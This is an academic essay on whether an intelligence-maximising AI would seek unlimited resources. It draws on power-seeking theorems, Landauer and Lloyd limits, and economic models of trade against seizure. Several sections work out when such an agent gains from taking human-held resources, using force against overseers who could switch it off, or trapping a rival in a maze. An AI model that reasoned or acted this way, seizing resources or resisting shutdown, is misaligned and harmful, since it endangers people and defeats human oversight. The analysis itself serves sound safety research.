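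Newer data show faster progress but do not separate its causes. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well the company's successive models, after pretraining, predict OpenAI code they have not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at once (*gw's Shortform*). If so, the jump reflects both research and increased computing power.

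Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that prediction error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

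On this evidence, an agent could probably become much more intelligent on the hardware it started with, and research would sometimes be a better use of its effort than expansion. But the evidence gives no reason to think that extra hardware stops being useful to an agent that wants as much intelligence as possible.

### What physics allows

Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A computer that erases a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The minimum is

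$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature (300 K) this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. With the whole output of the Sun, $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, an agent could erase at most about $1.3 \times 10^{47}$ bits a second at that temperature.

This limit applies only to erasing information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that an operation that loses no information, such as swapping 0 and 1, need not waste energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in such reversible steps. A real machine would still make errors, and correcting them leaves behind information that it eventually has to erase.

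Lloyd's own limit applies to reversible steps too. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. A computer with energy $E$ can therefore perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. For a one-kilogram computer, counting all of its mass as energy, the limit is $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. Splitting the energy between more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly. Memory has a limit of its own, set by the computer's entropy, which measures how many different states it can be in. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity tightens the limit on speed, to about $10^{47}$ operations a second for a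 one-kilogram black hole.

Computers may never get near these limits. In an ordinary laptop, almost all the energy is in the mass of its parts, and only a tiny fraction does any computing. The limit is proportional to energy, so twice the matter always allows twice the computing, and more matter would always be useful to an agent. But a kilogram of matter that achieved even a trillionth of Lloyd's limit would outperform all the computers that now exist, so an agent could increase its computing power enormously by making better use of the matter it already has.

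### Why a larger mind is slower

An agent that used all the Sun's power would also have to get rid of it as heat. At 300 K a surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so the agent would need a sphere about 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit. Running the machinery at 30 K would cut the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to a tenth, but the sphere would have to be a hundred times wider.

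Light takes about 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit, and no signal travels faster. In a mind that wide, a request from one side to the other and the reply would take at least 33 minutes, so fewer than 16,000 such exchanges could happen one after another in a year. An ordinary 3 GHz processor completes about six trillion cycles in the time one exchange takes.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd compares how fast a system can process information with how fast it can move information in and out. For a given ratio of energy to entropy, a system ten times as wide can do ten times as much processing for every bit that moves in or out. A large computer therefore suits work that divides into separate parts, such as testing a billion designs, while a compact one is better when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

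An agent that values only its own intelligence might get little from hardware too far away to contribute to the same train of thought. It could keep a compact core for its fastest reasoning and use the rest of its hardware for searches and simulations. An agent that values its successors' intelligence or the world's total intelligence could run a separate mind at each site, and would lose much less to communication delays.

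### The Sun and the Earth

Suppose that intelligence rises by one unit for each tenfold rise in power. This has the same logarithmic shape as the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, though it stretches the pattern far beyond their data. An agent already captures the whole output of the Sun except for the $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight that fall on Earth. Since that share is so small, its power is still about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. If it takes Earth's sunlight as well, it gains

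$$\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1.7 \times 10^{17}}{3.8 \times 10^{26}}\right) \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

units. To gain one whole unit it would need the output of nine more Suns.

The gain is tiny but positive, so an unlimited maximiser would pursue it if the expected loss from doing so were even smaller. That condition is demanding because, if one watt counts as level zero, the agent is at about 26.6 units, and a plan with more than about a 1 in 140 billion chance of destroying the agent would have an expected loss greater than its gain.

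Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* uses nearly the same figures to argue against the idea that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. As a share of the Sun's output, the sunlight that reaches Earth is like $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to. The argument seems right for an agent with a single goal.

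By the same arithmetic, an agent that valued leaving Earth its sunlight at even a billionth of a unit would leave it. Yudkowsky notes that about 800 gigawatts would be enough to run every human body, and this agent would lose roughly $10^{-15}$ units by giving up that much power. He doesn't find that reassuring, because he doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI such a value.

An agent with only as much power as humanity uses, about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, would gain nearly four units from the sunlight falling on Earth, about 20 billion times as much as the agent with the Sun would. An agent would lose little by sparing Earth only if it already had almost everything else in the solar system, and an agent built on Earth would probably have to start its expansion with the resources here.

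### If returns reach a ceiling

If intelligence rises by one unit for each tenfold rise in power until it reaches 20 units, and then rises no further, the agent reaches its maximum with $10^{20}$ watts, about a four-millionth of the Sun's output. Adding Earth's sunlight to that supply would not raise its intelligence.

If the agent's score can approach its maximum but never reach it, more power always raises the score. Suppose the maximum is 1, the score is 0 at one watt, and each tenfold rise in power halves the remaining distance to the maximum. With the Sun's output, the agent is about $10^{-8}$ short of the maximum, and the sunlight that reaches Earth adds roughly $10^{-18}$. The agent would still take that sunlight, but only if taking it lowered the score by less than this tiny gain.

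Nobody knows whether real returns have a ceiling. Pretraining error presumably has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists not knowing where that floor is among the problems with using pretraining error to set limits on AI development. Even at the floor, a model might become more capable in other ways, as o3 did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that individual improvements can run out, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. They also note that capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, but going from humanity's present power use to the Sun's output would take 13 more orders of magnitude.

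Returns don't have to diminish as fast as in the Sun example. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Their two fits together imply that ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. An agent that valued task length itself would therefore see far more benefit in a second Sun than one that valued the logarithm of task length.

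An agent may still want ever more resources when its intelligence has a ceiling. Once it reaches its maximum, it might want backup sites in case one fails. If each site has an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability that five sites all fail is $10^{-10}$, and a sixth site lowers it to $10^{-12}$. Each extra site adds much less protection than the last, but always adds some. An agent that maximises its total intelligence over time also needs fuel, and staying at the ceiling for twice as long takes twice as much.

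An agent with a fixed target has the least reason to expand, but Yudkowsky doubts that its use of resources would stay modest. If it is content with any plan that is good enough, it might build a maximiser to do the work, because that would be good enough too. This argument doesn't show that the agent would choose that plan over one that uses fewer resources, only that it might have no objection to it.

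### Which goals have no limit

If returns keep diminishing but never reach zero, the goals compare as follows:

| Goal | Does the agent want resources without limit? |
|---|---|
| Own peak | Yes, unless new hardware is too far away to join the same mind |
| Own total over time | Yes; without a discount, it would want more fuel even at a ceiling |
| Line of successors | Yes, and distance is less of an obstacle |
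| World total | Yes, and if separate minds' scores add up, a ceiling on each one doesn't change this |
| Intelligence in use | Yes, as long as it has problems left to work on |
| Fixed target | No, apart from reserves and whatever it spends on making sure |

Discounting changes what the agent wants first, but it doesn't turn any of these answers from yes to no. Suppose an agent that runs on one gigawatt can either add nine gigawatts of existing data centres today and gain one unit, or spend sixty years building solar collectors in space and then gain five. If it multiplies values by 0.95 for every year of delay, the five units are worth about 0.23 today, so it prefers the data centres. If it multiplies by 0.99 instead, they are worth about 2.7, so it prefers the solar collectors.

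Earth wouldn't be a priority for an agent that already has the Sun, even if the agent discounted future gains by 5% a year. Sirius, 8.6 light years away, is about 25 times as luminous as the Sun, so its output would add about 1.4 units. If getting there took 86 years, the gain would still be worth about 0.017 units today, nearly 100 million times as much as the gain from Earth's sunlight.

Impatience matters much more while an agent is small. Asteroids and empty orbits may offer more in the long run, but data centres, power stations and chip factories are nearby and already work, so an impatient agent has the most use for them. Nearly all of them belong to somebody, so the agent would usually have to rent, buy or take them.

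## When it pays to take resources that others hold

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an intelligent agent will trade and cooperate with others only while this brings it more than it could get by force or other means. Their theorems explain precisely why an agent would want resources from a place it doesn't care about, but they cover in much less detail what happens when somebody who lives there resists.

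### The regions model

The model divides the universe into $n$ regions. Region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and at each step the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for it. A fixed rule then gives the region's next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there. Some actions bring in new resources. A resource can be a technology as well as a material, so a distant region might stay out of reach until the agent has a spaceship.

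After a finite number of steps the agent halts. Its utility depends only on how things stand at the end, and it is a sum over the regions:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent carries out whichever feasible plan gives the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there directly affects its utility. An agent that values only its own intelligence is indifferent to almost every region that doesn't contain its hardware, but one that values the world's total intelligence isn't indifferent to a city, because the intelligence of the people there counts towards the total.

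Benson-Tilsen and Soares then define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that brings in at least one new resource and gives back everything the agent puts in. Mining ore with a drill that never wears out would be an example. If the agent doesn't need to put anything in, the lunch is free. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

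**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the agent's best plans. Then at least one best plan takes new resources from region $i$. Adding the lunch to the compatible plan takes nothing away from the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to what happens in region $i$, so its utility can't fall. But its utility may not rise either, in which case leaving the region alone would be just as good.

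**Theorem 2.** Let $u$ be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without anything from region $i$. Suppose the resources from a compatible cheap lunch there would make possible a plan $b$ for the other regions with

$$U(b) > u$$

Then every best plan takes something from region $i$.

**Theorem 3.** The agent may care about region $i$ a little. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states the region could be in. Every best plan still takes something from the region if

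$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

Suppose an agent can reach a utility of 50 without the ore in a valley and 60 with it. If it is indifferent to the valley's condition, it takes the ore. If the valley's condition can change its utility by at most 4, it still takes the ore, because leaving the valley alone would give it at most 54. If the valley's condition can change its utility by up to 15, leaving the valley alone could give it as much as 65, so the theorem doesn't determine whether it takes the ore.

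These conclusions are weaker than they may look, since buying a single lump of ore would count as taking something. The theorems also require a "cheap lunch", meaning that the agent gets back everything it put in. They don't cover a raid in which the agent uses up ammunition or loses some of its machines. They establish that an agent won't ignore useful resources that it can get without lasting loss.

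### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and turns the bit into X permanently. Changing a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, uses one unit. The agent wants 1s, and it multiplies the number in each region by that region's weight.

Take two regions of three bits each. Home starts as 000 and has a weight of 1. Town, where people live, starts as 101. If the agent left Town alone, it could burn one of Home's bits and use the energy to change another into a 1. The third would stay 0 for lack of energy, so Home would end with a single 1. With access to Town, its best plan depends on Town's weight:

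| Weight of Town | Home ends as | Town ends as | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.25 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.75 | X11 | 1X1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | XX1 | 111 | 7 |

Where several arrangements are equally good, the table gives one of them. An agent with no interest in Town burns all of it, and so does one with a slight interest, as in Theorem 3. As the weight rises, the agent spares more of Town and eventually sacrifices most of Home to improve it. But if the people of Town like 101, they lose in every row, because the agent always burns or changes the 0 in the middle.

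Benson-Tilsen and Soares take this as a warning about powerful agents in general. An agent can care about the place where people live and still rearrange it in ways they hate, because its idea of a good arrangement isn't theirs. This result depends on the agent having a simple goal for the region, since an agent that valued the pattern 101 itself would protect it. An agent that values the world's total intelligence is more like the one in the table, because it would replace people with better minds.

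They also doubt that Earth would be too much trouble to exploit. Each square metre of land receives roughly $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy. The biosphere therefore stores about ten days' worth of sunlight. This supply is small and can be used only once, but an agent in a hurry could use it before it had built many solar panels.

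### What the model leaves out

The model has only one agent, and it always knows what its actions will do. People can appear in a region only as part of the rule that determines how the region responds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only if the agent can already predict the results of dealing with them. Nobody in Town can hide a bit, form an alliance or threaten to burn Home in return.

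The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so nothing there can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent its death by adding a rule that it loses all its useful actions if some region enters a particular state, but they consider this ad hoc. The agent also finds the best plan without effort, whereas a real system might never discover a plan for seizing something.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems he examines, including the ones discussed here, don't adequately support the last claim. He also objects that such theorems often concern agents with little or no moral motivation. This objection matters for AI systems in general, but not for an intelligence-maximising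 agent, which by definition has no moral motivation. For that agent, the main problem is that the theorems leave out an opponent.

### Adding an opponent

Shulman's comparison between conflict and cooperation can be written as a simple condition. Suppose an agent wants resources that a rival holds. Let $V$ be their value to the agent, $p$ the chance of seizing them successfully, $c$ the cost of fighting, and $T$ the value of continuing to trade. If a fight ends the trade whatever its outcome, the agent gains from seizure when

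$$pV - c > T$$

With $V = 100$, $p = 0.6$, $c = 50$ and $T = 30$, seizure is worth 10 and trade is worth 30, so the agent trades. With $V = 200$, $p = 0.99$, $c = 5$ and the same $T$, seizure is worth 193, so the agent seizes. Any one of these three changes to the first case would be enough to make the agent seize. Raising the chance of success to 0.99 makes seizure worth 49, doubling the value of the prize makes it worth 70, and cutting the cost to 5 makes it worth 55. An agent that has traded honestly for years might therefore switch to seizure after a single improvement in its weapons.

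Resources can lose value when somebody takes them by force. A chip factory is worth much less if its engineers flee or wreck the machines, while a patch of desert gets the same sunlight whoever owns it. $V$ should be the value of what is left after the fight.

The condition also ignores what the agent might lose by failing, apart from the trade. If failure costs it a further $L$, for example because the rival shuts it down, then seizure pays when

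$$pV - c - (1-p)L > T$$

In the second case, a 1% chance of failure deters the agent only if $L$ is more than 16,300, about eighty times the value of the prize. Being shut down could be that bad for an intelligence-maximising agent, because it could lose all its future growth. An agent that expects a lot of growth therefore has reason to avoid even small risks, unless the rival would be a danger to it anyway.

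Whether seizing resources pays also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose renting a data centre gives the agent a gain of 3 a year indefinitely, while seizing it gives a one-off gain of 40 after costs, because the hardware soon fails without its owners to maintain it. If the agent multiplies the value of a gain by 0.95 for each year of delay, renting is worth 60, so the agent keeps renting. If it multiplies by 0.9, renting is worth 30, so it seizes the data centre.

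An agent that seizes resources gains hardware but loses a trading partner, and it isn't always obvious whether seizing or trading would leave it more powerful. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents will pursue power by default, but he thinks it may predict little because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. It helps to know that the agent's goal is to maximise intelligence, but we would still have to estimate how each option would affect its intelligence.

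### When stealing is punishable

The rival in this condition still doesn't make any choices. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, lets the rival respond. In his first model, a superintelligent AI with no concern for human welfare wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys or steals the zinc. If it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it, perhaps with fines, limits on its electricity and computing, or loss of internet access.

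The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so its choice depends on whether the humans would punish it. Suppose the zinc it could steal is worth 10 to them. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would take resources worth 4, they will do it. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc. If punishment would take resources worth 15, they are better off accepting the loss, so the AI steals. Against a government that reasons this way, the AI would do best to keep each theft too small to be worth punishing. In practice, governments often spend more on catching a thief than the stolen goods are worth, because they expect other thefts if they don't.

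Thompson then considers cases where humans have less power. If the AI is too strong to punish but has competitors, people can move to a less greedy one, so each AI has a reason to limit what it takes. If people are trapped with a single AI, it is like a dictator who taxes the population without ruining it, provided it cares enough about next year's taxes. For an AI with no long-term stake in humanity, Thompson draws on research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, so if people threaten to produce only enough to live on, the AI has a reason to pay them in advance. He expects the worst outcome only if humans can't punish the AI, can't leave, and the AI doesn't care about the future.

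All three arguments assume that people produce something the AI wants. This would be true of an early intelligence-maximising agent that relied on human engineers, power stations and chip factories. It is less likely to be true of an agent that could run the factories itself. Such an agent would lose nothing if people stopped working, and might have a better use for their land.

### Producing and fighting

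Economists have also studied what happens when property isn't secure and each party must split its effort between producing and fighting. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) and Stergios Skaperdas's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992) are two of the best-known papers on this. Fighting adds nothing to output, but it affects each party's share of the output.

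In a simple version of such a model, one party has 1,000 units of resources and the other has 100. Whatever they don't spend on fighting becomes output, and each receives a share of the total output equal to its share of the total fighting effort. When each side makes its best choice given what the other does, the poorer side puts all 100 units into fighting and the richer side puts in about 232. The richer side ends up with 537 units and the poorer with 232, more than twice what it would have produced in peace. Hirshleifer called this kind of result the paradox of power. A poor party can gain this way because it gives up little output by fighting.

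This result, which might seem to be good news for humans facing a much richer AI, assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. If each unit the richer side spends on fighting is 1,000 times as effective as the poorer side's, the richer side spends only about 10 units and keeps 99% of the output. It ends up with 980 units and the poorer side with 10. The richer side would have 20 units more if both sides' property were secure, so it could still gain from a deal that prevents a fight. Skaperdas shows that conflict isn't inevitable in such a setting and that cooperation can coexist with one side dominating the other.

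Neither side in this example can eliminate the other. An agent could do so if it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist it. Its $p$ would be close to 1 and its $c$ close to 0, so the condition for seizure would reduce to $V > T$, meaning that people's resources are worth more to the agent than trade with them.

### Why not go elsewhere?

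Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, sees no reason for violence between humans and AIs. Humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs can expand into the whole universe. He expects them to leave Earth and "never look back", as most of our ancestors left the East African Rift Valley. He also thinks that science depends on exchanging ideas freely and peacefully, so AIs capable of living in space would be peaceful from the start.

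Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can exploit both the asteroids and Earth. To show that it would leave Earth alone, Tipler would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources, not just that there were more elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about Earth's sunlight. Tipler's analogy doesn't help him much, since millions of people still live in the Rift Valley. In the same essay, he also suggests that AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart, but he doesn't explain why they would stop there.

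Tipler's argument works better for matter than for sunlight. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, and burning a kilogram of dry wood releases less than a third of that. An agent living among the asteroids would therefore have little reason to come back for fuel. But if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would block Earth's light without coming here. An agent still on Earth could use the planet's resources without having to lift them out of its gravity.

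An intelligence-maximising agent would want to exchange scientific ideas with anyone who could teach it something. That gives it a reason to preserve them, but not necessarily to leave them in control of their planet.

### Comparative advantage and the land under it

If the agent stays, trade might still protect people. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall appeals to the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight.

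You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make on your own. Joe works eight hours to get twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours to make himself. Hall infers that AIs will gain from trading with us however productive they become.

The arithmetic is right, but it only compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone, and omits the option of taking his workshop. Without Joe, you could make eight doohickeys in two hours and 48 widgets in the other six, so trading with him gains you four widgets a day. If you could put a machine as productive as you in Joe's workshop, it would make 64 widgets a day. Even after paying for the machine and for Joe's eviction, you would probably be better off without him. In the condition, $T$ is 4 widgets a day and $V$ could be as much as 64.

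Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. After cars arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in something, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but he points out that the theory doesn't imply this would have been more profitable than taking it, because the land could be worth more than anything its owners' labour could produce. To keep their share of the sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same sunlight, which he thinks would be rather odd.

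Even an AI that never stole anything might pay too little for people to live on. *What will remain for people to do* argues that some paid work could survive even if AI did every economically useful task more productively than people. It points to comparative advantage and to customers who might prefer a human or think that a moral judgement requires one. But that work wouldn't necessarily pay well. If a machine can do Joe's daily work for two cents' worth of electricity and hardware, a customer with no preference for Joe won't pay him more than two cents. He might live comfortably on rent from his workshop, but only if something other than comparative advantage protects his ownership of it.

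Hall makes a better argument with figures he quotes from a World Bank study published in 2006. In high-income countries, wealth came to about $439,000 a person. About $9,500 of that was natural resources and $76,000 was produced capital, such as factories and roads. The other $353,000 was intangible, mainly people's education and skills and the value of institutions. An invader who got only the natural resources and produced capital would have about a fifth of the total. $V$ is therefore much smaller than one would expect from the country's wealth, and $T$ is larger.

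But those figures measure what things are worth in an economy run by people. An agent would value human skills highly while it needed them, but very little once it could do the same work with fewer resources. An intelligence-maximising agent would constantly work towards that point, because learning to do what people can do is part of becoming more intelligent. The more it succeeded, the less it would gain from trading with people, while the land and sunlight people hold would keep their value.

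Hall himself worries about inequality, mainly among AIs. He writes that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources might weaken the evolutionary pressure to cooperate. He also observes that any two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a resource that both could use, which is close to the view he argues against.

### Pitchforks and torches

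Mark Waser's case for cooperation relies partly on fear of retaliation. *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (Waser, 2014) recalls his earlier argument that a sufficiently far-sighted intelligence would understand that selfishness works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". On this argument, $c$ is higher than it looks, because a theft from one person can turn many others against the thief.

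He also reports a reply from Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, that an AI might be too powerful for the villagers to threaten. Their 2010 paper, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examines three ways greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour: an AI could find benevolence useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman consider all three insufficient or unlikely unless somebody designs the AI for the purpose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise accept Waser's argument only for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

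Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually win even if nobody can threaten the AI. An intelligence-maximising agent could value other minds because they may notice what it overlooks. It might keep some people for that reason, or build a variety of minds of its own and give them the resources that people were using. Waser also concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

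### Two agents in a maze

None of these arguments shows how often agents with unrelated goals get in each other's way, but they always do if the total at stake is fixed. Jacob Stavrianos studied games of this kind and defined a player's power as the most it could expect to achieve, averaged over its possible goals, given how the others play. Two beginners at chess both have a lot of power, because a good enough player could beat either one. As both improve, neither can count on the other's mistakes, and their combined power falls until it equals the fixed total. After that, one player can gain power only if another loses it. The total amount of land and sunlight is fixed in this sense, while the total gains from trade can grow.

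Edouard Harris, then at the company Gladstone AI, tested a more general case by simulation. The world was a grid in which an agent could move from cell to cell and received a reward that depended on where it was. Harris used a measure of power that Alex Turner and colleagues had developed for a single agent:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

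Here $R$ is a randomly chosen goal, which assigns a reward to each state, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can get by starting in state $s$ and pursuing that goal as well as possible. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state. The factor in front turns the rest into an average reward per step, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over all the goals. A state has high power if it is a good place to start, on average across the goals.

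The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent looks. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a reward one step later counts for a tenth as much, so the agent cares about little beyond its next move. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps later counts for about 90% as much. In a maze, short-sighted agents had the most power at any junction, because a junction offers several immediate moves. Far-sighted agents had the most power near the centre of the whole maze. Power was concentrated in fewer places when agents looked further ahead. Harris took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for those places.

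Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, then put two agents in a 31-cell maze. Agent H stood for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. Agent H learned how to pursue each of its possible goals while Agent A moved at random. They then froze Agent H's behaviour and trained Agent A to do as well as possible against it. They meant this to represent an AI that learns so much faster than humans that humans seem to stand still.

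The two agents' goals were statistically unrelated. For every combination of positions, Harris and simonsdsuo calculated how much power each agent had, and then how the two amounts were correlated. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They ran the experiment both with agents that could pass through each other and with agents that couldn't occupy the same cell:

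| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent had a goal of harming the other. When the two agents had identical goals, their power matched perfectly.

Surprisingly, the agents in the left column interfere with each other even though they can pass through each other. This happens because of how the experiment assigned rewards. Each combination of the two positions had its own random reward, so whenever Agent A moved, Agent H faced a new set of rewards. This design created some of the conflict. Agent H also couldn't adjust to what Agent A had learned, whereas a person would try to. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as examples, not a systematic study, and say that assigning rewards differently might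 change them.

Physical contact had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents lost power when they stood next to each other, because each blocked one of the other's moves. In one position beside Agent A, Agent H's power fell from 0.680 to 0.640 when the two could no longer share a cell. Both agents were better off apart, and this shared interest made the correlation less negative.

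Contact made the conflict worse when the agents were far-sighted. One corridor in the maze was a dead end, and Agent A had the most power when Agent H was inside it and Agent A was close enough to block the exit. Signs of this appeared quite abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, because trapping another agent is valuable only to an agent that looks many steps ahead. So a patient agent, which has reason to trade with a rival that is a source of future income, can also have reason to confine a rival that is in the way.

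In the maze, Agent A couldn't attack Agent H and had nothing to take from it, but it benefited from being able to restrict what Agent H did next. Harris told a reader that Agent A still preferred to keep its own options open rather than close the corridor, since it would have had to stay at the entrance to keep Agent H inside.

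## When interference counts as a threat

People who own nothing that an intelligence-maximising agent wants may still be able to switch it off, limit what it does or change its goal. This matters even if the agent doesn't fear death or resent orders, because it stops improving once it is switched off and improves more slowly if somebody confines it to a small computer.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats the possibility of interference as a discount. Let $X^*$ be what the agent could expect to achieve if nobody ever interfered, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

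$$X^* - vL$$

This holds for almost any goal that takes time and needs the agent to keep working on it. $v$ depends on both whether people can interfere and whether they want to. An engineer who has the off switch but is happy with the agent adds little to $v$, and so does a hostile stranger with no access to the building.

Clark argues that the agent has an incentive to reduce the discount only if doing so saves more than it uses up. Otherwise the agent has reason to regret the discount but not to act on it.

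### What force has to beat

Suppose growth is worth 1,000 to the agent if it continues and 100 if somebody stops it, and the chance of being stopped is 2%. The expected loss is 2% of 900, which is 18. The agent could remove the danger by force at a loss of 5, but this may provoke retaliation that ends its growth. Or it could lose 6 by making a concession, such as giving up some of its computing time, that leaves nobody with a reason to stop it.

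| Response | Direct cost | Expected loss of growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the danger | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Use force, with a 3% risk of retaliation | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Use force, with a 0.5% risk of retaliation | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Make the concession | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Force beats tolerating the danger only if the risk of retaliation is below about 1.4%. To beat the concession, the risk has to be below about 0.11%, or one in 900. The second threshold assumes that the concession removes the danger completely. If the concession only cuts the chance of being stopped from 2% to 0.5%, its expected loss rises to 10.5, slightly more than that of force with a 0.5% risk of retaliation.

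If the stakes are higher and uninterrupted growth is worth a million, the agent can expect to lose about 20,000 by tolerating the danger and about 5,000 by using force with a 0.5% risk. The direct loss from using force no longer matters much, so an agent choosing between force and tolerance would just compare the two probabilities. A fixed concession of 6 would lose it far less than either. But if it conceded 1% of all future growth, it would give up 10,000, twice what it would lose by using force. Overseers who wanted a deal with a very ambitious agent would therefore do better to ask for a fixed amount than for a share.

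The length of the agent's plans also matters. If the chance of being stopped is 2% every year, the agent has only a 36% chance of going fifty years without interruption. But using force against one overseer may make all the others more willing to stop the agent, and fear on both sides can give each a reason to strike first.

Interference can also help. Suppose the overseers sometimes stop the agent from making a mistake that would destroy it, leaving it with 100 instead of 0. If nine interventions in ten were like this, their gains would exactly cancel the losses from the tenth, and the agent would have no reason to mind being overseen. Clark's argument covers only what he calls settled agents, which expect no such help. An intelligence-maximising agent that rewrites its own code has many chances to ruin itself, so a competent overseer could be worth having at first. The agent would gain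 less from an overseer as it got better at checking its own work.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

Omohundro argued from examples such as the chess robot. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general theorems instead. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its goal assigns a reward to each state. The agent is optimal, meaning it always finds the best plan for its goal.

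The theorems measure power as Harris later did for mazes, by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

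These figures depend on which goals we consider likely. Someone certain that the agent loved being switched off would conclude that being off gave it the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking any goal and counting all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states.

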